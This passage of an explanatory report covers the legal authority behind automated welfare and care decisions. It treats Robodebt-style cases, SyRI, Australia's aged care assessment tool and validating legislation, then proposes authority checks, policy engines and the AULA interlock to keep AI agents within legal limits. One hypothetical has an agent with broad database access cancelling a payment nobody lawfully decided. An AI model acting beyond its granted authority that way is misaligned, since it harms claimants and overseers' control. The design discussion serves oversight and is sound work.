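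The formula was also unreliable. Richard Eppink, the claimants' lawyer, later said that the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it meant to base the formula on, because they contained errors or made no sense. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, Winmill held in 2016 that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". The state agreed that year to develop a new system, but it had not introduced a fair one by 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

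### A statute that breached a higher law

Dutch legislation expressly authorised the government to use System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined personal data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or other fraud. A group that included human rights organisations challenged the legislation itself. Dutch judges cannot overturn a statute for breaching the country's constitution, but they must disregard one that conflicts with a binding treaty. The Hague District Court ruled in 2020 that the SyRI legislation did not comply with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the same right to private life that Bridges relied on (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

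The court accepted that the state had a pressing need to detect fraud. It still concluded that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between that need and people's privacy, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. An important reason was that the state had not revealed the risk model or the indicators it used, so neither the people affected nor the judges could check how the model worked. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020) reports that the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI.

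The judgment shows that the advice to look for a statute before automating is incomplete. An official who looked would have found that parliament had clearly authorised SyRI, but would also have had to ask whether parliament could validly authorise it in that form.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

At around the same time, a larger scandal was emerging over how the Dutch tax office paid childcare benefits. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the office often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A small shortfall or a missing document could leave them owing tens of thousands of euros. The office treated many of these parents as fraudsters and refused to let them repay in affordable instalments.

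From 2013 the office also used a machine-learning model to choose which applications officials should check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax office €2.75 million. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials were not told why the model had given an application a high score.

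The tax office therefore failed in both ways. It used information the law did not allow it to use, and accused many honest people of fraud. Its demands for full repayment are harder to classify. The office believed the law gave it no choice, and for years the Council of State, the highest administrative court, agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that officials could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had actually paid. A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

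Officials used the model to help decide which families to investigate, but the repayment rule, not the model, determined how much those families lost, which was the harshest part of the affair.

### Would better accuracy have helped?

Suppose each system had made no errors at the task its agency gave it. Most of the legal problems would have remained.

| Case | Main failure | With a perfectly accurate system |
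|---|---|---|
| Targeted Compliance Framework | Authority | Every penalised person would really have lacked an excuse, but nobody would have considered whether to cancel. |
| Bridges | Authority | Police would have matched faces correctly but still had too much freedom over whom to look for and where. |
| Ledgerwood | Authority | People would have received the right hours under a rule that the state had not properly adopted. |
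| MiDAS | Judgment | Innocent people would have escaped penalties, but those who had committed fraud might still not have had a fair chance to respond. |
| K.W. v. Armstrong | Judgment | Budgets would have matched people's needs, but the letters would still have failed to explain any cuts. |
| SyRI | Higher law | The state would have had a stronger argument about the benefits, but no one outside could have checked it. |
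| Dutch childcare benefits | Both | Officials would have investigated fewer honest families, but a parent with a small shortfall could still have lost a year's benefit. |

More accurate decisions would have made the most difference to the people in Michigan and Idaho, even though their lawyers relied on due process. Fair notice requirements limit an agency's authority, so a lawyer could reasonably put both cases in the first group. They are in the second because most of the harm came from wrong answers to questions the agencies had the power to decide. Winmill's ruling against Idaho also suggests that American judges can treat a very unreliable formula as a constitutional problem in itself.

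How to classify MiDAS's errors depends partly on facts that Michigan has not explained. Gongwer, a state politics news service, wrote that officials had never really said whether the software had malfunctioned or people had given it the wrong criteria. The difference matters legally because fraud requires intent. If the software was supposed to look for signs of intent and misread them, its mistakes were within the agency's authority. But if officials set it to treat any mismatch between two records as fraud, the agency was asking the wrong question, which would be an error of law.

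*Bridges* is debatable for the opposite reason. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a public authority acts unlawfully if it breaches a Convention right, so the police needed sufficiently clear rules to use the cameras lawfully. Someone could still describe the problem as poor management, because the police already had the power to use cameras, and the Metropolitan Police later satisfied a court by writing a better policy, without any new power from Parliament.

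SyRI would fall into a different category in Britain. A British court can formally declare an act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, but the act remains in force until Parliament or ministers change it. Officials could therefore have kept using an identical British system with full statutory authority.

The Dutch repayment demands show that whether a decision is classified as authorised can change over time. Before October 2019, an auditor who compared the demands with the case law would have recorded them as authorised, and an official who asked for only part of the money back would have seemed to be breaking the law.

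## When the law makes the tool's answer final

Robodebt relied on a calculation that the law did not allow. By contrast, the law requires officials to accept the calculation made by Australia's aged care assessment tool, and they have no legal power to correct it even when they think it is wrong about what someone needs.

### How the tool sets a funding level

Support at Home, a federal programme that began on 1 November 2025, subsidises care for older people who want to stay in their own homes. How much someone gets depends on their classification level. An assessor interviews the person, usually at home, and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The answers can include results from 11 standard clinical tests.

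An algorithm then converts the answers into a level. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based. According to internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), it works in three layers, considering first what the person can do, then how well their existing help meets their needs, and then "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of someone with similar abilities. A separate algorithm decides how urgent the case is. Finally, a second official, the assessment delegate, approves the level.

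The delegate has a power under section 78 of the Aged Care Act but must use it according to the methods in the Aged Care Rules. The department told assessment organisations that section 81-10 of those rules allows only the ongoing level of home support that the tool produces. Assessors can depart from the result only to recommend a different kind of support, such as end-of-life care or a place in a residential home.

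The software still has an override button, which asks for a reason, and the department said it would monitor how often assessors pressed it. The obstacle to changing a result is therefore legal rather than technical. A delegate who moved someone from level 3 to level 4 would exceed their authority even if level 4 was right. The applicant also could not complain that the delegate had applied a policy too rigidly, because that objection only works where the law leaves a choice.

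Suppose parliament changed the benefits office's act so that the commissioner must cancel a payment, after notice, whenever the office's program *reports* an income above $600. The program confuses Karl with his namesake and reports $900. The commissioner had no power to cancel the payment under the old act, because Karl's real income was $450. The cancellation would be lawful under the new act, and Karl's payslips would be irrelevant to a court deciding whether the commissioner had the power to make it.

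The aged care rules don't go quite that far, because an applicant can still dispute what the assessor entered. The applicant has 28 days to ask for a review. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) explains that reviewers can reassess the person and enter new answers, but cannot change how the tool uses those answers. *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports the outcomes of 541 review requests. Applicants withdrew 215, and another 102 came from people with no standing to ask. Reviewers upheld 92 of the remaining decisions and changed or set aside 132.

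That is a success rate of 59 percent among the cases reviewers decided. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so we can infer little from this figure about assessments in general. But if reviewers cannot change the formula, most of those 132 changes presumably came from different answers, which suggests that the answers are less reliable than the calculation makes them seem. If assessors think a level is too low, the arrangement also gives them a reason to adjust the answers until the formula produces the level they think is right.

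The legal authority for one part of the tool is less clear than the department's instructions imply. In an October 2025 email, an official noted that the rules spell out the first two layers but not the statistical equations in the third. If delegates must classify people by a method that the rules prescribe, an applicant could argue that an unpublished equation is not such a method. Whether that argument succeeds would depend on how the rules refer to the algorithm. An applicant who won would not be entitled to a higher level, and the government could then add the equations to the rules.

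### Why the government wanted a fixed result

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the department told a Senate hearing the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, gave the reasons in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). He said trained people still make the clinical assessment, and the automated part only applies the rules, which "have to be the same for everyone". He also credited this approach with cutting the wait for an assessment from ten months at its worst to a median of under a month.

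Consistency is a serious argument against overrides when money is limited. If assessors could raise levels freely, two people with the same needs might get different amounts depending on who visited them, and every increase would leave less for people still waiting. Rae said a Senate bill to restore the override would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026) calls these figures unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

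They are also hard to reconcile with the minister's other claim, that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a small number of people. An override could cost billions only if assessors used it often, either because they were too generous, which is possible, or because the tool had set a great many people's levels too low.

Rae pointed out that only half a percent of 260,000 recent assessments, or about 1,300, had led to a request for review. This is weak evidence that the rest of the people assessed were satisfied, because someone whose answers were correct but whose level seemed wrong had little to gain by asking for a review.

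His distinction between a human assessment and an automatic rule is partly fair. Many benefits work by automatic rules, and nobody expects an officer to override the $600 limit because $640 feels close enough. But that limit is itself the policy, so once the office knows someone's income, there is nothing else to get wrong in applying it. A care level is an estimate of how much help a person needs, so the tool can apply its formula perfectly and still be mistaken. A strict lawyer could argue that the person is entitled only to what the formula produces. The minister didn't argue this, since he accepted that the tool did not capture some people's needs.

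### The evidence about its mistakes

Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers are not neutral, because they earn more when their clients have more funding. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), which is harder to discount, lists flaws in the tool, long waits and co-payments among the factors that are too often speeding up older people's decline.

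The ABC's investigative programme *Four Corners* reported in August 2026 that the tool systematically underestimates the needs of people with frailty, mental illness or cognitive problems, and that most of the questions do not affect the result. This summary comes from the press release *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool*, issued by the Australian Greens, who want to abolish the tool.

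Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that errors in the 11 clinical tests can compound when the tool combines them. If each test were right 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57 percent of people. The real effect is probably smaller, because few people need every test and many errors would not change a person's level. The article also objects that nobody has studied what happens to people after the tool classifies them.

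The department relies on 22,002 assessments from a trial in 2023, and on more than 200,000 later ones that it used to refine the algorithm. It hired a consulting firm, Taylor Fry, to review the trial data. The firm mainly considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside funding decisions without determining them. It called such a trial period prudent, and said its scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also found that assessors had used the cognition tests very little during the first half of the trial. The review did not show that the data were good enough for a system that binds officials, though they may have been good enough for one that advises them.

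### The Ombudsman and the Senate

The Commonwealth Ombudsman decided in April 2026 to investigate the tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* supported the decision and called human oversight essential. On 2 July the Senate passed the override bill, which would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority. Only the governing Labor Party opposed it. That morning Rae had promised a narrower change that would let a delegate refer an unusual case to the head of the department, who could depart from the tool's result.

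In August the government used its majority in the House of Representatives to shut down debate on the bill. Senator Anita Green had argued for the government that "unfettered discretion" for assessors would undermine fairness and slow access to care, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). On 18 August the Senate went further and agreed to a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool. No senators' votes were recorded, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). The motion described the tool as "untested, structurally flawed", Aged Care Insite's *Senate backs call to scrap aged care assessment tool* reports. The motion was a political defeat for the government, but a motion of one house cannot change the rules, so delegates still had to accept the tool's results.

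In his report of 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations, on transparency and on independent monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He called the tool a "technological black box". A departmental official had written a year earlier that it was not a black box, because experts could examine the algorithm if the department let them. The two descriptions could both be right, since outsiders cannot inspect equations that an agency does not release. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

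He did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or estimate how often they were wrong. He also noted that the department's trials had used earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. The strongest official criticism of the tool is therefore about its transparency and the lack of any means of correction, and its error rate is still unknown.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates replace the tool's result with their own decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its own plan. A Senate committee's interim report also called for an immediate law change to allow overrides, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The government expects its own process for "exceptional circumstances" to start in January 2027,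 and an independent review of the tool to report in the first half of that year.

The Medical Republic reported that Kate Chaney told parliament the government's fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". If officials apply it that way, it will help someone whom the tool places several levels too low but do little for someone who gets level 4 and should probably have level 5, which may be the more common error. Rae also wanted the assessment organisations, not the older people, to decide which cases to refer. These organisations work under contracts with the department, which has been monitoring their use of the override button, so some may be reluctant to refer many cases.

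### Disability budgets and the tribunal

The NDIS is moving in a similar direction. The bill to reform it passed the Senate on 18 August 2026 and became law two days later (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore*, 2026). It largely kept to cuts from the May budget, which had forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years (SBS News, *NDIS reforms set to become law*, 2026). Weisenberger, who strongly opposes the act, writes that it gives decision-making powers to a computer program. Chaney said in September that the government was introducing automated tools to decide who is eligible and then how much support they get. The budget tools follow the aged care model. A person assesses someone's support needs, and software generates a budget from the assessment (Healthed, *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*).

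Weisenberger also says that the act removes the right of appeal. In March, before the act passed, Chaney had described a restriction that still allowed appeals. Under it, the Administrative Review Tribunal could order the agency to reassess the person and run the tool again, but could not set the budget itself.

If the law gives the official no choice about the budget, a tribunal conducting merits review has none either. Someone whose assessment was inaccurate could still benefit from a new assessment. But if the assessment was accurate and the formula set the budget too low, the tribunal would send the case back and the person would get the same budget. Chaney's paper recommends that in high-risk cases an outside reviewer should be able to make a new decision without the tool.

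### Making old decisions lawful

In aged care, parliament provided the legal authority before the tool's results became final. Parliament can also provide authority years after officials have acted, as it did for income apportionment, a method of calculating welfare payments.

The problem arose because employers' pay periods often overlapped two benefit fortnights. Services Australia divided the pay evenly over the days it covered and assigned each day's share to the fortnight that day fell in. But the law at the time assigned wages according to when the person first earned or received them, as in *Chaplin*.

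Suppose Ada's pay covers the last week of one benefit fortnight and the first week of the next, and she worked all her shifts in the earlier week. Her benefit follows the same formula as Nadia's, $600 a fortnight less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. The table shows her total benefit over the two fortnights.

| Ada's pay | Benefit if her wages count when she earned them | Benefit after apportionment | Effect on Ada |
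|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0 + $600 = $600 | $175 + $175 = $350 | Loses $250 |
| $700 | $325 + $600 = $925 | $500 + $500 = $1,000 | Gains $75 |

This was milder than Robodebt's averaging because the agency started from Ada's actual payslip and moved her wages by days, not months. Moving them could still create a debt she did not owe or hide an overpayment she had received.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a statement on the lawfulness of the practice in August 2023. A second investigation examined how the agencies were handling the affected debts. Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report* says Services Australia had unlawfully apportioned income from about 2003 until December 2020, when a new rule for counting wages took effect. The High Court's 2026 ruling in *Chaplin* confirmed that, under the old rule, officials could not spread wages over two fortnights just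 because they did not know when the person had earned them.

In 2025, before that ruling, Parliament passed the Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act, which retrospectively validated the use of apportionment before December 2020. The act also set up a scheme to pay people with affected debts up to $600. If Ada had a $250 debt from her larger pay, the calculation behind it was unlawful when the agency made it. The act treats that calculation as having always been lawful, even though the facts about when she worked are the same.

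### What validation leaves of the limits

Limits on authority can still matter even though Australia's constitution doesn't prevent a parliament from removing them afterwards. In 2015 the High Court held that a New South Wales anti-corruption commission had misunderstood its powers, which cast doubt on many of its past investigations. The state parliament validated them within weeks. Travers Duncan, a businessman whom the commission had found corrupt, argued that this undermined the courts' role in correcting jurisdictional errors, which *Kirk* protects. The High Court disagreed, because the courts could still enforce the limits and parliament had only changed what the limits were.

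There is a good case for validating apportionment. To recalculate 17 years of payments correctly, the agency would need to know which days people had worked, and many people will have thrown away their payslips. A correct calculation would also increase some debts, as it would for Ada's $700 pay. And parliament set the limit, so parliament could vote publicly to change it.

Some legal defects in automated decisions cause no real loss. The company in *Khan Properties* had filed its return late, and the amount of its penalty was not in dispute. If nobody validated such penalties, late filers would get a refund because a computer had made a decision that the law assigned to an officer.

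But each of these arguments could have supported a law to validate Robodebt. Old payslips were just as hard to find, and averaging also understated some people's debts. If parliament had validated averaging in 2020 instead of leaving the government to refund the money, Nadia's false debt would have become a lawful one. The main difference between the two schemes is how far the calculations differed from what people earned. Accuracy does not give an official legal power, but a parliament can sensibly consider it when deciding whether to excuse an official who acted without that power.

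Validation, like the retrospective fix after *Khan Properties*, also weakens an agency's incentive to check its powers early. People with a good claim lose the most, because a validating law can take away their legal argument as well as their money.

A fairer law would validate the decisions but preserve the claims of people who could show that the unlawful method cost them money. It would be more expensive and would favour people who keep their payslips. The flat cap in the 2025 act is simpler to run, but $600 would not cover Ada's loss if her pay had straddled two fortnights this way ten times.

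## Building legal limits into an AI system

Anyone who compared the statute with what the software did could have spotted several of these failures in advance. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, for example, the statute called for a decision that no officer was making. An agency can make this comparison in every case with an authority check, a component separate from the model that tests each proposed action against the legal limits before it takes effect. The check does not assess whether the model's answer is correct, so an accurate or confident answer can still fail it.

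### A register of powers

The check needs a list of the limits, called the authority register, with an entry for each action the system can take that affects someone's rights. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises Australian agencies to identify the legislative authority for automating a decision as well as for the decision itself, and to cite the section of legislation behind every rule they program. The benefits office's entry for cancelling a payment might look like this, with an invented section number and dates.

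| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Act | Cancel a weekly payment |
| Provision | Section 40 |
| Holder of the power | The commissioner |
| Delegation | Officers in the positions listed in the document the commissioner signed on 2 February 2026 |
| Preconditions | The person receives the payment and earns more than $600 a week. The office has given written notice, waited 14 days and considered any reply. |
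| Permitted outcomes | Cancel the payment or leave it unchanged |
| Discretion | Yes, because the section uses "may" |
| Authority to automate | None. The program may gather facts, send the notice and carry out an officer's decision. |
| Questions about meaning | Principal lawyer, payments |
| In force | From 1 July 2024 |

The check blocks any act that has no entry. It would stop an agent from halving Tomas's payment, even though many people would think that a sensible compromise.

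A lawyer should write and sign each entry, because a mistake in the register will recur in every case. The delegation field should point to the signed document instead of copying names from it, since officers change jobs. If parliament later added a deeming provision to the benefits act, the lawyer would put its section number in the "authority to automate" field and widen the program's role only as far as that provision allows.

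### Checking twice

The office should run the check before the model receives the case and again before changing the payment. The early check keeps forbidden material, such as a partner's wages, away from the model. It also prevents a recommendation from influencing officers in a case where the office has no power to act. The later check is necessary because, during the 14 days' notice, Ruth might lose her new job, a reply might arrive or an officer's delegation might end.

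```
BEFORE THE MODEL RUNS
  find the register entry for this act, in force today
  no entry                                     -> REFUSE
  person does not receive the payment          -> REFUSE
  inputs include forbidden material            -> REFUSE
  otherwise                                    -> RUN THE MODEL

BEFORE THE ACT TAKES EFFECT
  repeat the checks above
  outcome is not one the entry permits         -> REFUSE
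  no notice, or fewer than 14 days since       -> REFUSE
  income is unverified or disputed             -> REFER
  income is $600 a week or less                -> REFUSE
  no officer has decided since the 14 days     -> REFER
  a reply has no response in the reasons       -> REFER
  that officer had no delegation at the time   -> REFUSE
  otherwise                                    -> RECORD, then ALLOW
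```

REFER sends the file to an official, and the check runs again after the official has dealt with it. The model's confidence score does not appear in the code.

| | Ruth | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $900 a week | $900 a week | $640 a week |
| Model's recommendation | Cancel, 97% confident | Cancel, 99% confident | Cancel, 80% confident |
| Notice | Sent 15 days ago, no reply | None | Sent 15 days ago, and his reply explains that his overtime is about to end |
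| Result | REFER | REFUSE | REFER |
| What happens next | An officer with a delegation cancels, and the check allows it | The office has to send the letter and wait | An officer reads the reply and chooses |

In Ines's case, the model gives the correct answer with high confidence, but the check still blocks the decision. A better model would get the same result, because the office has not sent the required letter.

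Ruth's case goes to an officer because the word "may" leaves even an easy case to someone with the power to decide it. If the office thinks referral is pointless when nobody disputes the income, it can ask parliament to write "must" for those cases. The check does little more for Tomas than ensure that an officer deals with his reply, so he may still need merits review.

The check can fail in Karl's case because the model has confused him with someone of the same name who earns more. If the check takes the income figure from the model, it will find $900 and let the case through to an officer, who may also miss the error. The check should fetch the figure separately, using Karl's tax number. Even then, the tax record could be wrong, and the cancellation would exceed the office's power despite passing every test. ALLOW therefore means only that the check has found no breach.

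### Who gets the referral, and what goes on file

A case that calls for discretion has to go to someone who holds the delegation, so an "oversight team" can't decide it unless one of its members does. A doubt about the meaning of the act should go to the lawyer named in the register. For example, if an officer doesn't know whether the 14 days start when the office posts the letter or when it arrives, the lawyer can decide which reading the office will use and add it to the register entry, so other officers don't have to guess.

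The Ombudsman advises agencies to avoid automating any discretion until they have independent external legal advice, because the courts have not clearly decided whether an official must exercise every discretion personally.

For each act, the office should record the provision it relied on, the officer and delegation, the evidence for each precondition, the version of the model and the result of every test. The Ombudsman similarly recommends an audit trail with links to the delegations at every stage. For Robodebt, such a record would have had to include evidence that the person earned a steady income, which was missing in hundreds of thousands of cases.

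The record also has to show which version of the law applied. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that this requires two dates: the date on which a provision applied to the act, and the date on which someone evaluated the act using the version then in force. Suppose the office reviews Tomas's May payments in August, when the limit for May is $600. In September parliament raises the limit to $650, backdated to 1 May. An auditor who then looks up the limit for May will find $650 and may think the officer made an error. If the record shows that the officer used the law as it stood in August, the auditor can see that the officer applied it correctly and that parliament changed it afterwards.

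### Powers to grant but not refuse

OPC expects parliament to set out what a system may do. Parliament could define that scope by outcome, letting a program make decisions in people's favour but not against them.

Suppose the act let a program grant a $300 hardship payment to anyone with verified savings below $500, while only an officer could refuse or pay less. Leila, who has $120, would get the $300 the same day. An applicant with $2,000 would go to an officer, no matter how strongly the model's output favored refusal. The register would need separate lists of permitted outcomes for the program and for officers, and the program's list would contain only "grant in full". The Senate's aged care bill would have given human assessors a similar one-way power over the tool's results.

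One-way powers save officers' time for the decisions where a mistake would harm one person rather than the public. They also keep most of the speed of automation if most applications succeed.

One-way powers, which let a program grant applications but require it to refer the rest to officers, can still harm applicants if the officers are slow. If a program pays most people in minutes and the rest wait three months for an officer, those people have in effect been refused for three months. Officers may also learn that the program would not grant the applications it refers, and start refusing them by habit. The office could reduce that risk by also sending officers some applications chosen at random. Some grants also hurt other people. Approving a factory affects its neighbours, and when a fund is limited, every payment leaves less for the next applicant. One-way powers suit benefits with clear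 conditions and no fixed pool of money, provided the agency doesn't later pursue people for amounts its own program paid them by mistake.

### Permission to use a database

Organisations already have tools for limiting what software can do. Access control determines which accounts can read or change which records. Policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar, apply written rules that can also depend on the circumstances. A rule might let an account change payments only during office hours.

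Engineers are adapting these tools to AI agents. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, separates giving a model access to a tool from permitting a particular use of it. Its rules return "allow", "prompt" or "deny", much like the three results in the benefits office's check.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes another design, which handles chains of delegation. The system removes expired permissions, then allows an action only if every link in the chain permits it. For example, a commissioner might be allowed to notify, cancel and pay, an officer to notify and cancel, and the officer's agent to notify and pay. When working for that officer, the agent could only notify. This resembles the legal rule that nobody can delegate a power they do not have.

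An administrator grants permissions in a computer system, while parliament grants statutory power. If the IT department gives an agent write access to the payments database so that it can correct addresses, the same access may let it set Ruth's payment to zero. Her money would stop, but nobody would have lawfully cancelled it. The commissioner has the legal power to cancel payments but may never have had access to the database.

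Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes between what an agent can do, what role it has and what it is permitted to do. A research agent might be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker without having permission to place it. An instruction in the agent's prompt may steer its behaviour, but it does not create an enforceable limit.

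In that design, the person an agent works for declares the outer limit of its authority. That may be enough for a company spending its own money, but a public agency also has to trace the declaration back to a statute. If the delegation lets only two senior staff cancel payments but the office's policy engine lets all of them do it, the engine will reliably enforce an unlawful rule.

### Law written as code

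Policy engines work well for rules about who may do what. "Rules as code", the practice of writing legal rules in a form that software can execute, is more directly aimed at determining whether someone meets the conditions in a statute. The idea goes back at least to 1986, when Sergot and Kowalski published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. New Zealand started its Better Rules programme in 2018. In 2020, New South Wales turned a regulation on community gaming into code, and its consumer regulator used that code to build a compliance tool.

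OpenFisca, one of the best-known tools, is an open-source engine for tax and benefit rules. Another program sends it a person's circumstances, and OpenFisca returns a calculated result.

Catala is a programming language designed around the way statutes are written, with a general rule in one place and exceptions in others. Suppose section 12 of the benefits act set the limit at $600 and section 47 raised it to $900 for people in hospital. In most languages the programmer would have to merge the two sections. Catala lets the programmer code each one beside its own text, where a lawyer can check it, and then applies the general rule unless an exception takes priority. *Catala* (2021), the founding paper by Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, reports that the language could express complex sections of the US tax code and the French family benefits calculation, and proves that the method for translating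 Catala into a simpler language is correct. The proof does not cover translating the statute into Catala, which still depends on people reading the law correctly.

The Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) is developing its own engine, *regelrecht*, which stores legal texts as structured data, runs them as fixed logic and returns each result with an explanation of how it was reached. Many of its tests come from the explanatory memoranda that accompany Dutch laws. These are a good source because they let the developers compare the code with what the drafters said they meant.

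In March 2026, a congress of about 250 policymakers, lawyers, technologists and others launched a plan to spread machine-readable rules across Europe, according to Digital Government's *Presentation of Rules as Code action plan* (2026). France's public finance administration already uses Catala for parts of its tax law. But Blycha and colleagues say that most such work is still at the pilot stage and focuses on prescriptive rules, such as tax calculations and benefit eligibility.

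These projects mostly determine what someone is entitled to, but the register has to cover more than that. A calculator can produce the correct amount even when the officer relying on it has no delegation to make the decision. The benefits office could use rules as code to find the income limit that applied on a given date, and a policy engine to check the delegation and the notice.

### The AULA proposal

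In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues published the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a proposal for keeping AI agents within legal limits. Under AULA, an independent registry lists each AI system and links it to a legal person who is accountable for it. That person signs "smart legal instruments", documents that set out the system's authority in both ordinary language and clauses that software can evaluate. A "legal interlock" attached to the agent checks each significant act against those clauses before the agent can proceed. The interlock can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person or forward it to another system that holds the necessary information. It then records the result and the version of every provision it applied.

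At the benefits office, the interlock would do roughly what the pseudocode does. The commissioner could not use an instrument to give herself more power than the act gives her. The paper accepts a similar limit when it discusses coding legislation itself, since the coded clause would have only the authority that the legislation gave it.

AULA largely addresses problems that arise when agents from different organisations deal with each other, as when one bank's agent pays another's and neither bank can tell whom the other's agent acts for. A single agency, such as a benefits office, doesn't have these problems because it knows whose agent it is running. It needs the interlock and the records, but could probably do without the rest.

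The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. A badly drafted instrument can do more harm than good. Someone determined to avoid the system can run agents outside it. If two organisations' interlocks disagree, the system usually detects this only after the act. The claims that AULA would prevent certain failures altogether are "design claims" that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. Simulations are under way on a supercomputer, but the authors have not published results.

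The authors also have a financial interest. Two companies, Nooriam and LexChip, have filed provisional patent applications on the architecture in Australia and the United States. Most of the authors work for Nooriam, and three of them also work for LexChip. Their paper recommends requiring AI agents to register before they can participate in the economy, which would create a large market for systems like theirs. The authors plan to let anyone implement the two communication protocols, but the paper grants no licence to the patents.

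None of this undermines the distinction between technical and legal authorisation, which anyone can check against the law. But it is a reason for caution about the much larger claim that economies cannot keep functioning without this kind of infrastructure. So far, that claim is supported by arguments but no measurements.

### What a fixed check gets wrong

Many statutes use words that no programmer can reduce to a test. OPC's examples include whether someone has "appropriate qualifications" or has made "reasonable efforts", and whether something is in the public interest. The check only has to identify that the entry calls for a judgment and confirm that someone with the power to make it has done so and recorded the evidence, so it does not have to define these words.

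The harder cases involve words that look precise. Everyone at the benefits office may think "income" is clear until a claimant's sister lends her $2,000. A program that fails to detect that a case is unusual won't refer it to a person. The best remedy is to let the claimant trigger the referral, which is why the pseudocode sends any disputed income to a person. This protects only people who read and answer their letters, and Robodebt showed that many people don't.

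A related worry is that programmers end up deciding what the law means. Somebody has to choose whether the $600 is before or after tax, and whether "a week" means this week or an average over several. *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, Lokin's (2026) inaugural lecture as a professor of lawmaking in the Netherlands, is about the legislature's control over digital implementation. The Ombudsman's guide recommends that the coded rules follow the structure of the act, that agencies settle any anomalies through their governance process, and that outsiders help verify rules based on disputed interpretations.

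Agencies have always used staff manuals to settle questions like these, often without anyone outside the agency knowing. Code needs more safeguards because it applies an interpretation to everyone at once, whereas an officer who thinks a manual is wrong can say so in a case she is handling. An agency should therefore publish its interpretations with the name of the lawyer who adopted them, and suspend the use of any that a tribunal rejects. Under that rule, Robodebt's averaging would have stopped at the tribunal's first decision against it, at least until the department appealed or found a lawful method.

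The law also changes while the code stays the same, as happened when "must" became "may" in the Targeted Compliance Framework. An agency could make an entry lapse whenever parliament amends the section it is based on. Australia's Federal Register of Legislation has a free interface that returns a law as it stood on any date, so a program could compare the text every night. Most countries' registers, however, do not notify software when a law is amended. Comparing texts also would not reveal that a court had changed its interpretation of the law, as in the Dutch childcare ruling of 2019.

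Letting entries lapse also has drawbacks. If a trivial amendment makes a cancellation entry lapse, some people keep their payments a little longer, but if it makes a grant entry lapse, people like Leila go without money. The Ombudsman advises making sure that a trained officer can always take over and decide by hand, which works only if the agency still employs enough trained officers.

A check of this kind cannot fully test limits that depend on the officer's reasoning, such as the duty to consider Tomas's reply. The record should mark these limits "not tested" so that nobody mistakes a clean record for a finding that the decision was lawful.

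An officer might still approve every referral. Someone who receives 400 in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. AULA would ensure that the system does exactly what the officer approved, and it could require approvals from separate parties for the most serious acts. The AULA paper concedes that the system would record a thoughtless approval but not prevent it. The benefits office could limit the number of referrals per officer and hide the model's recommendation until the officer has recorded a view. If it does neither, it will have a file showing that an authorised person decided each case. That may be worse than having no file, because it will be harder to challenge.

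### Letting the model read the law

The main alternative to a fixed check is to let a capable language model read the benefits act itself and rely on it to recognise the limits of its own authority. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes a similar approach, arguing that developers should design agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws and to refuse illegal instructions.

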